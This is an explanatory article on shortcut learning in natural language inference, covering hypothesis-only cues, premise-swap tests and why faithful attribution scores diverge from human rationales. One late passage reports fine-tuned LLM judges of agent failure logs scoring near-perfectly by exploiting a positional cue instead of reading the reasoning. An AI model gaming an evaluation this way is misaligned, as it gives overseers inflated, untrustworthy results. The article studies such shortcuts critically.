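# Why faithful explanations of shortcut-reliant models should disagree with human rationales

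## What are faithful explanations, human rationales and shortcuts?

In the task of natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", the correct label is entailment.

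A person explaining this label would probably point out that dogs are animals and that a field is outdoors. If asked to highlight the relevant words, the same person might mark "dogs" and "field" in the premise and "animals" and "outdoors" in the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "outdoors" is among the words most closely tied to the entailment label in the dataset this example comes from. A model could therefore answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains "outdoors", without using "dogs" or "field".

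If a model works like this, a truthful explanation of its answer has to identify the telltale word, so it will differ from the evidence that people mark. Scoring explanations by how well they match that evidence can then rank a false explanation above a true one.

### The task and the words people mark

The two dogs come from instructions given to crowd workers. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed about 2,500 workers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became hypotheses. For the caption about the dogs, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on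 a couch". The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds 570,152 pairs. Four more people labeled each pair in about a tenth of the corpus. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%, so the "correct" label is often a majority vote.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) then collected reasons for the labels. Workers read the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and wrote an explanation using those words. Both the highlighted words and the written explanations are human rationales, which are evidence people give for the correct label, and the procedure doesn't involve a model.

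The instructions shaped what people highlighted. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment pairs and at least one in each sentence for contradiction pairs. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues also encouraged them to focus on the non-obvious elements and skip whatever the hypothesis repeats from the premise. When the researchers graded 1,000 of the written explanations, they found an error rate of just under 10% overall and almost 20% for entailment, partly because workers tended to give one reason where the pair required several, such as explaining that dogs are animals but forgetting to mention the field.

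### Attribution methods

A human rationale is evidence about the sentences, so evidence about the model has to come from the model itself. For text, this evidence is usually a score for each input word. An attribution method computes these scores, which are meant to measure each word's importance to the model's output. Researchers show the scores as a heat map over the text or highlight only the few highest-scoring words.

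The most direct procedure is to delete a word, run the model again and record how much the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) scored a word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label after the word was erased. A negative score means that the model does better without the word. In a favourable film review containing the phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" got a strongly negative score because it pushed the model towards the wrong label. Deletion typically requires one run of the model per word.

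Gradient methods score the importance of each word without changing the sentence. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Words with large gradients count as important. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a refinement called integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the real one. The paper does not address how the input features interact or what logic the network applies to them. This is a gap for NLI, because the step from "dogs" to "animals" is a relation between two words, which a separate score for each word cannot express.

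LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many copies of the input with random words missing and record the model's output on each. They give more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Then they fit a simple linear model *g* to the outputs of the real model *f*, choosing *g* to make this sum small:

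Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z ranges over the copies. Limiting the number of words in *g* keeps the result readable, and the coefficients of *g* are the importance scores. The fit holds only near the input being explained, and if the model is strongly non-linear even there, there may be no linear function that describes it well.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose LIME or another method highlights "dogs, field" for the example pair. People might find this explanation convincing even if it is not true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore insist on separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output.

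An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier. It will tend to produce sentences that people like, but nothing guarantees that those sentences describe the classifier. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it would convince nobody because nobody could read it. Copying people's own reasons would produce a perfectly plausible explanation with no information about the model.

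The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure by asking people about an explanation or comparing it with what they marked, but faithfulness is harder to measure. Lyu and colleagues report that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and that researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation short of the whole model can be completely faithful, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

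### Shortcuts and annotation artifacts

The rule "answer entailment if the hypothesis contains *outdoors*" is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A shortcut fits the training data and works on new examples from the same source, but it fails when the data change systematically, while the intended rule still works.

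Their toy case is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the pictures by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the researchers controlled for position. Testing it only on pictures with the same layout could not have exposed this, because position and shape give the same answers there. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended rule, since "intended" refers to what people expected the network to learn.

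Text classifiers also rely on shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that on one post it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Auditors hope explanations will reveal such shortcuts, and this one was useful because it highlighted words that no sensible person would have marked.

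In NLI, shortcuts usually come from how people wrote the data. Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artifact" for a pattern that the annotation process leaves in a dataset and that helps reveal the label. They trace some of these patterns to workers' habits. For example, a worker who needs a sentence that is certainly true can replace "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". The sample sentence about the two dogs contains both words, and the researchers think it probably primed the workers.

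An artifact is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a rule that a model follows. An artifact makes a shortcut possible, but showing that a particular model uses the shortcut requires separate evidence. An artifact also doesn't make an individual example wrong, since "There are animals outdoors" does follow from the premise.

### Scoring a highlight

Most experiments on explanations reduce both the explanation and the human rationale to sets of words. Let E be the words that the explanation highlights and H the words that people marked. Agreement, the measured overlap between the two, then has these standard formulas, which Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, set out in the same form:

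precision = |E ∩ H| / |E|

recall = |E ∩ H| / |H|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the explanation's words that people also marked, and recall is the share of people's marked words that the explanation found. F1 combines them and is high only if both are. All three require human rationales and run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning closer agreement. A score of 1 is hard to reach, even for people. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) report in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, that individual e-SNLI annotators matched the majority of annotators with an average F1 of about 0.80.

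DeYoung and colleagues measure faithfulness with two other quantities. Let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label on the full input x.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without E)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(E alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing words the model relied on should lower its confidence. Lower sufficiency is better, because those words alone should nearly restore the original output. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a highlight that suffices scores near zero. Some papers, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverse the sign for this reason, so comparing scores across papers requires checking which convention each one uses. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident after words are removed.

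Neither formula contains H, so neither needs human rationales. But human rationales can still influence how long the highlight is. An attribution method scores every word, so someone has to decide how many words make up the highlight. DeYoung and colleagues either set that number to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset or average the results over several fixed fractions of the text.

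Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 whenever the hypothesis contains "outdoors" and 0.3 otherwise, and a person has marked the words "dogs", "field", "animals" and "outdoors".

| Highlight | Precision | Recall | F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| dogs, field | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| dogs, field, animals, outdoors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

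The highlight "dogs, field" agrees better with the person than "outdoors" does, although the model uses neither "dogs" nor "field". The four-word highlight gets the best possible value in every column, even though three of its words play no part in the model's answer. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't penalize surplus words, which is a reason to compare highlights of equal length or to measure brevity separately, as Muscato and colleagues do.

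Deletion tests are harder to interpret on real models than on this one. "Outdoors" alone is not a sentence, and Lyu and colleagues warn that a model's confidence may fall merely because such a fragment is unlike its training data. They add that testing by deletion in effect treats deletion as the true explanation and judges other methods against it. The scores also depend heavily on the model. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) computed the sufficiency of human rationales across six datasets and got generally positive values for the language model BERT and generally negative ones for its successor, ModernBERT. They conclude that sufficiency by itself gives only relative information.

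Current work usually labels plausibility and faithfulness scores correctly. For example, the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) classifies F1 against human rationales as a measure of plausibility. But adding the two kinds of score together is still accepted practice. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) ranks methods by the sum of two agreement scores and comprehensiveness, minus sufficiency, on the view that a good rationale should be both plausible and faithful. A gain in agreement can then offset a loss in faithfulness.

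## How do we know when a model ignores the premise?

An explanation that highlights only "outdoors" is faithful if the model bases its answer on that word alone, and unfaithful if the model compares the premise with the hypothesis. So we need to know which of these the model does before we can say whether a faithful explanation should disagree with human rationales. Researchers began with a simpler question about the data, which is how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label.

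### Cues in the hypotheses

Gururangan and colleagues looked for words that occur unusually often with one label. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

PMI is zero if the word carries no information about the label and positive if the two occur together more often than they would by chance. A rare word can get a high PMI by accident, so the researchers added 100 to every count before computing it.

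The highest-scoring words point to how workers wrote quickly. To write a sentence that had to be true, they made the caption vaguer, with words like "instrument" or "person" and with "some" or "at least" in place of an exact number. For a sentence that might be true, they added a detail that the caption left open, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a superlative ("favorite", "first") or a reason, often introduced by "because". For a false sentence, they negated something ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing") or switched to an incompatible activity, such as "sleeping", which rules out almost anything else a person might be doing in a photo. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that "nobody is" and "nobody has" occur only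 in contradictions.

Sentence length is a cue too. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by just deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of all entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels.

Even the strongest cue words are fairly rare, but together they cover a lot of the data. Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model, a simple classifier that uses single words and word pairs but no other information about word order. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. When they repeated the experiment on Multi-Genre NLI (MNLI), a successor to SNLI with premises from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone speech, the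 classifier reached 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

Also in 2018, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural hypothesis-only model on each of ten datasets (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*). The table gives test-set accuracy in percent, except for MNLI, where the figures come from the development set.

| Where the hypotheses came from | Dataset | Hypothesis-only | Most common label |
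|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote them | SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| | MNLI | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| People only labeled ready-made pairs | SciTail | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| | JOCI | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| | ADD-1 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| | SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| | MPE | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Programs converted them from other datasets | SPR | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| | FN+ | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| | DPR | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The gain is largest for SNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses, but human writing can't be the whole explanation, because the model also did well on SPR, whose hypotheses come from templates. There it beat the best published result at the time, 80.6%, from a system that was also given the premise. One SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and a model might get many like it right from general knowledge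 about judges. Poliak and colleagues allow that using such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, though it isn't in the spirit of NLI. A high hypothesis-only score therefore doesn't always indicate an artifact in the narrow sense.

The cues are hard to remove afterwards. If someone removes all contradictions that contain "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed examples and becomes a cue for those labels.

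Hypotheses written by language models give away the label even more often than those written by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. A hypothesis-only version of BERT reached 86–96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The generated text is very repetitive. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict the premise, and 97% of its uses of "outdoors" are in entailed hypotheses. A simple classifier using only ten words passed 60% accuracy on each of the three datasets but barely beat guessing on SNLI. These are raw outputs, and most published datasets of this kind go through some filtering.

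### From the data to the model

All of these results come from models that never received a premise. A full-input model trained on the same data could learn the same cues, but won't necessarily. Proebsting and Poliak say they don't know how much the cues in their datasets would harm a full-input model.

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI and MNLI test sets into "Easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three full-input models on both parts. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. The gap was wider on MNLI, where it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

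The gap is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Easy examples could also be simpler for a model that does compare the sentences, since inferring "animal" from "dog" is simple. The Hard examples are by definition the ones the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so DIIN's 72.7% accuracy on them must come from something that classifier doesn't use. This could be the premise or subtler cues in the hypothesis.

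Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, illustrate the missing step with a human learner. Someone who had to learn NLI from hypotheses alone would have to learn the cues. Given the premises as well, the same person might still learn to do the task properly.

One can test whether a full-input model ignores the premise by changing the premise, keeping the input looking normal, and checking whether the answer changes. This is better than giving the model the hypothesis with no premise, where the answer might change only because the input is unlike the training data. Deletion-based scores of faithfulness have the same problem.

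### Editing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, where it reached 91% accuracy with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then picked test examples that a model could probably solve by a shortcut, because either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labeled them correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became correct.

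For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts its original premise, in which the girl is walking an ox in a lush green field. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the label changes to entailment. A model that answers from the hypothesis alone must give the same answer both times, so if it was right before the edit, it is wrong afterwards.

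The full set has 600 examples, half of them from SNLI, with 50 for each change of label. The other half comes from a related task, in which the model decides whether an additional sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. One researcher made the edits, and the other labeled the results without knowing the intended label. Their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 for the SNLI half), though far from perfect. The full-input model's accuracy on the SNLI half was:

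| Label before the edit | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

This averages to about 73%, and the model scored 75–76% on the related task. A word-counting model given both sentences scored only 16% on the SNLI half, so simple word cues in the new premises don't explain the result. RoBERTa uses the premise in most of these examples.

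The 42% accuracy is an exception that deserves more attention than Srikanth and Rudinger give it. In these cases, the original hypothesis adds some detail to the premise, and the edited premise now confirms that detail. The model still got 29 of the 50 wrong, possibly because it treats added detail as a sign of "neutral" regardless of the premise. That would be exactly the artifact that Gururangan and colleagues described, but 50 examples are too few to establish it. In the related task, Srikanth and Rudinger also found a small group of examples where the model was highly confident before the edit and just as confident in the old, now incorrect, label afterwards. They attribute this to strong artifacts that override the context.

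They conclude that a high hypothesis-only score shows that a full-input model might be ignoring the premise, but not that it is.

### The counterfactual attentiveness test

Rewriting premises by hand takes time, and Srikanth and Rudinger tested one model. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets. For NLI, their counterfactual attentiveness test goes as follows:

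1. Run the full-input model on the development set and keep only the pairs that it labels entailment or contradiction.
2. For each of these pairs, keep the hypothesis and replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen other example. Do this five times.
3. Run the model on the new pairs. Two unrelated sentences should almost always be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer.
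4. Count how often it does. This share is the model's attentiveness.

Suppose a model answers "entailment" for the premise "The other men shuffled" and the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around". If we replace the premise with "The dog barked" and the model still answers "entailment", it probably didn't need the premise for its first answer either. This test doesn't work on pairs that the model already labels neutral, because neutral is also the right answer after the swap.

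The test depends on random pairs being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 new pairs from each dataset by hand and found that all 50 were unrelated in MNLI and in RTE, an older NLI dataset with only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. In SNLI, only 70% were unrelated, so they left it out. SNLI's photo captions mention the same men, women and dogs over and over, and its annotators assumed that both sentences describe the same scene where that was reasonably possible. Under this convention, a premise about a man standing at a chalkboard contradicts a hypothesis about a person with a big bag walking over rough terrain, even though the two sentences come from different photos.

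The results differ far more between datasets than between models. On RTE, every fine-tuned model had an attentiveness of at least 97%. On MNLI the scores ran from 46.9% to 81.8%, so the least attentive model kept its answer for more than half of the swapped premises. Cues in the data don't fully predict whether a model will ignore part of its input. In reading comprehension, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage or report that there is none, models that received only part of the input beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points. Full-input models trained on the same data still had an attentiveness above 95%, and on SQuAD2.0 it was between 97.6% and 99.5%.

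Elazar and colleagues also tested GPT-3, which they prompted with instructions and a few solved examples instead of fine-tuning it. On MNLI its attentiveness was 92.9% with no examples, 66.0% with three and 62.0% with nine. Its ordinary accuracy rose over the same range, so judging by accuracy alone, the examples would have seemed to help. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had memorized parts of MNLI, which would help on the real pairs but not on the swapped ones. But memorization alone doesn't explain why attentiveness fell when examples were added. The examples may instead have taught GPT-3 which kinds of hypotheses go with which labels. By contrast, the attentiveness of Flan-T5-XL, a model trained on many tasks with instructions, stayed close to 99% with or without examples.

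A high score on this test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model could pass by using a different shortcut. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could answer "entailment" whenever the two sentences share many words. Random pairs share few words, so it would pass.

Low scores can also be misleading. Workers wrote each MNLI hypothesis for a particular premise, so a model trained on MNLI has had little practice with unrelated sentences. It might use the premise in normal pairs and still handle a random pair badly. One of the paper's own results fits this reading. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly mismatched pairs, labeled neutral, to T5-large's training data, the model's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned to rely less on hypothesis cues, or it may have learned only how to handle mismatched pairs.

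This may also partly explain why the two papers seem to disagree. Srikanth and Rudinger found a model that mostly followed careful edits to premises on SNLI, while Elazar and colleagues found models that often failed to react to random premises on MNLI. The papers used different datasets and changed the premises in different ways, and neither ran the other's test on its own data.

### Cues that need both sentences

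A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only model does poorly on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two datasets to show this. In one, they copied each SNLI hypothesis three times, once per label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can't do better than chance, since identical inputs have three different labels, but a full-input model can read the answer from the premise. A premise-only model would detect this shortcut, so in the other dataset they put a code word in each sentence and made the label depend on the pair, so that neither word reveals it alone. For example, if the premise contains code word A, the label is entailment when the hypothesis contains B, contradiction when it contains F and neutral when it contains D.

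Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one additional word from each SNLI example, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had previously gotten wrong. With the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the single word "camera", it correctly answered "contradiction". A camera doesn't contradict crying, but children who look at a camera in SNLI's captions are usually smiling, and the most similar training examples pair a smiling child with a hypothesis about a crying one. Since "camera" is in the premise, a model that uses this cue would appear to take the premise into account in a test that swaps premises.

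Larger language models are sensitive to another cue of this kind. In several NLI datasets, the verbs in entailed hypotheses are on average more common in everyday text than the verbs in their premises, and the reverse is true for non-entailed pairs. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) split a test set by whether each pair fits this pattern and scored models by the area under the curve (AUC), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Llama 3 8B scored 74.0 on the pairs that fit and 61.7 on the rest. After fine-tuning on a separate set of inference examples, it scored 85.2 and 62.5, so nearly all of the improvement was on pairs that fit the pattern.

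Word frequency carries some information about entailment, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, "X whispers to Y" entails "X talks to Y". Some of the gap before fine-tuning may therefore exist because pairs that break this pattern are harder. The gap's growth with fine-tuning is better evidence that the models learned the cue. It grew for all four models that Cheng and colleagues tested, though only slightly for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters.

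The limits of a low hypothesis-only score also apply to newer datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two versions of the language model Gemma 3 scored only 21–29 when given only the hypothesis. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts because these scores are below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. But the models were only prompted, not trained on the dataset, so they had no chance to learn its writers' habits. A classifier trained on the hypotheses would be a stricter test, though it would still miss any cue that depends on both the premise and the hypothesis.

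### Do current language models still use these cues?

Large language models have another hypothesis-only shortcut, which *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls attestation bias. A model relies on whether it has memorized the hypothesis as true, which the researchers measured by asking it about the hypothesis separately. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that models are likely to answer "entailment" for a hypothesis they classify as true, whatever the premise. This cue comes from the model's general training rather than the dataset's wording, so a PMI table of the dataset's words wouldn't reveal it.

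The most direct evidence on recent models and the older, word-based cues comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They gave eight language models NLI examples with something missing, such as all nouns or the whole premise, and measured how much of each model's advantage over chance was left:

R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged input − chance) / (accuracy on intact input − chance)

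Without the premise, the six models scored this way kept between 17% and 39% of their advantage on MNLI. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, kept the most, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 55%. It had no MNLI examples in its prompt, yet it did about as well as a simple classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on MNLI's hypotheses alone, which reached 54.3%.

OLMo's developers publish its training data, so it was possible to search for MNLI test items and check whether memorization might explain the model's robustness. Premises that appear in the data were no more robust to damage than the others. Whether the simple classifier had solved an item mattered more. When the premise was missing, OLMo 3 32B lost 18 points less on the solved items than on the rest. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words like "not" and "no", it lost slightly more on the solved items than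 on the others.

The pattern was clear for three of the four open models. For the commercially hosted ones it was patchy or absent on MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote a new test. They took sentences from Wikipedia pages too recent for any of the models to have learned from, and had two other language models write hypotheses. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI, and others were written under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. A negation word appears in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of those written to avoid the cues.

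When the nouns were removed from these new items, all eight models kept more of their advantage on MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on cue-free ones (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed for all seven models tested this way. The set has only 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free items, and most were labeled by a single volunteer. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which could affect the comparison. Still, the reversal is hard to explain without the cues.

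These experiments show what current models rely on when part of the input is missing. On intact items without cues, the eight models scored 93–98%, so they can clearly draw the inference without a cue. But when a pair contains both a usable premise and a cue, either is enough for the right answer, so accuracy doesn't show which one the model used. There is good evidence that current models can use hypothesis cues, but only weak evidence of how often they do so when they have both sentences.

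How a model learned the task probably makes a large difference. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports a case outside NLI, in which language models act as judges that read the log of a failed AI agent and identify the step where it went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors, and in all but one log the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. A judge could therefore be correct 99.7% of the time by picking the last step with reasoning, without reading any of that reasoning.

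Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but not the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on these logs, lost 4 and 9 points. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels lost 31 to 99 points. Before the change, the fine-tuned judges had scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1 had scored 58.8%, so a leaderboard would have put the judges that depended on the cue far ahead.

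## Why should a faithful explanation of a shortcut differ from the human rationale?

Suppose an experiment has established that a model labels a particular pair from the hypothesis alone. A truthful explanation of that label has to leave the premise out, even if people consider the premise essential. This conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. The model's output for this input depends on only some of the words. Call this set U, for "used".
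2. A faithful explanation credits the words in U and no others.
3. People mark the words that are evidence for the correct label. This set is the human rationale, H.
4. U and H are different sets.

If all four conditions hold, a faithful explanation differs from the human rationale. F1 equals 1 only when the highlight matches H exactly, so the faithful explanation also scores lower than a copy of the rationale.

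Two of these assumptions concern a particular model and input, so they need experimental support. One is that the output depends on only some of the words, which researchers can test by swapping or editing the premise. The other is that the model uses different words from the ones people mark. This is not always true, because people sometimes mark the word that the shortcut uses.

A faithful explanation, by definition, credits the words the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter more to the model's decision than others, so a heat map that credits an unused word is false. Human rationales mark evidence for the correct label, also largely by definition, because the instructions ask annotators to mark it. More careful annotators would follow the instructions better, but that wouldn't bring their rationales any closer to the words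 the model uses.

Under a looser definition, a faithful explanation could omit some of the words the model uses. The argument then holds only if people marked at least one word that the model doesn't use, because otherwise a partial explanation could still match H. A shortcut that ignores the premise meets this condition whenever people marked anything in the premise.

Almost every word shifts a real neural network's output a little, so saying that the output depends on only some of the words is an idealization. More realistically, a few words account for nearly all of the output, and a faithful explanation ranks them far above the rest.

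Jacovi and Goldberg also reject having people judge explanations directly, without marking words beforehand, as a test of faithfulness, because someone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They exclude correct labels from such tests too, since an explanation method should also work for wrong predictions. If a model wrongly labels the pair about the dogs "contradiction", an explanation that matched the words people marked would give evidence for entailment, which is not the model's answer.

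### A classifier with two cue words

A small made-up classifier shows how the scores behave when we know exactly what the model uses. For any pair of sentences, let

P(entailment) = sigmoid(−1 + 2[outdoors] + 1.5[animals])

where [outdoors] is 1 if the hypothesis contains that word and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for [animals]. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. For the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", the sum is 2.5 and the probability is 0.924. Without the two cue words, the sum is −1 and the probability is 0.269. No term refers to the premise, so replacing "Two dogs are running through a field" with any other sentence changes nothing.

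Suppose again that a person marked "dogs", "field", "animals" and "outdoors".

| Highlight | F1 | Output without these words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals, outdoors | 0.67 | 0.269 | 0.655 | 0 |
| dogs, field | 0.67 | 0.924 | 0 | 0.655 |
| dogs, field, outdoors | 0.86 | 0.622 | 0.302 | 0.193 |
| dogs, field, animals, outdoors | 1.00 | 0.269 | 0.655 | 0 |
| all 11 words of both sentences | 0.53 | 0.269 | 0.655 | 0 |

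The highlight "animals, outdoors" contains exactly the words this classifier uses, and "dogs, field" contains none of them, yet both have the same F1 against the human rationale. The three-word highlight has a higher F1 than "animals, outdoors", although it omits a word the classifier uses and includes two it doesn't. The full human rationale gets a perfect F1 even though the classifier uses only half of its words.

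Comprehensiveness and sufficiency separate the first two rows clearly, but they don't distinguish the true explanation from the last two rows. The reason is general. Let E be any highlight and w a word that the model doesn't use. Whether w is present makes no difference to the output, so

p(x without E and w) = p(x without E)

p(E and w alone) = p(E alone)

and both scores stay the same when w joins the highlight. Nine of the 11 words are idle here, and each can be in or out, so 2⁹ = 512 different highlights share the best possible pair of scores. Only one of them contains no idle words.

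Deleting one word at a time identifies the words this classifier relies on. The output falls by 0.302 without "outdoors" and by 0.193 without "animals", and deleting any other word doesn't change it. But those two drops add up to 0.495, while deleting both words lowers the output by 0.655. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps rely on what they call the linearity assumption, which holds that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. They don't endorse this assumption, and even this classifier violates it when we measure contributions in probabilities. Separate scores can therefore identify the right words without fully describing how those words jointly affect the output.

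### How high agreement can go

For a model that ignores the premise, we can calculate the best agreement that a faithful highlight could reach. Suppose people marked m words, k of them in the hypothesis. A highlight that gives the premise nothing shares at most k words with the rationale, so

recall ≤ k / m

For F1, let t be the number of shared words. The formula for F1 then simplifies to 2t / (|E| + m). The highlight has at least t words, so F1 is at most 2t / (t + m). This grows with t, and t is at most k, which gives

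F1 ≤ 2k / (k + m)

For the pair about the dogs, k is 2 and m is 4, so recall can't exceed 0.5 and F1 can't exceed 0.67. The highlight "animals, outdoors" reaches both limits.

If two thirds of the marked words are in the hypothesis, F1 is capped at 0.80, which is about how well individual e-SNLI annotators matched the majority. If the share is smaller, even a perfect explanation of a hypothesis-only strategy scores lower than a typical annotator. Under the e-SNLI highlighting rules, the cap is always below 1 for entailment and contradiction pairs, but neutral pairs have no such cap because all their marked words are in the hypothesis.

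We can also use the cap to detect some false explanations. If we know that a model ignores the premise, any highlight with an F1 above the cap of 2k / (k + m) must contain a premise word that the model doesn't use, so the explanation is at least partly false. A score below the cap doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful. For example, the highlight "There, are" scores zero and is also false.

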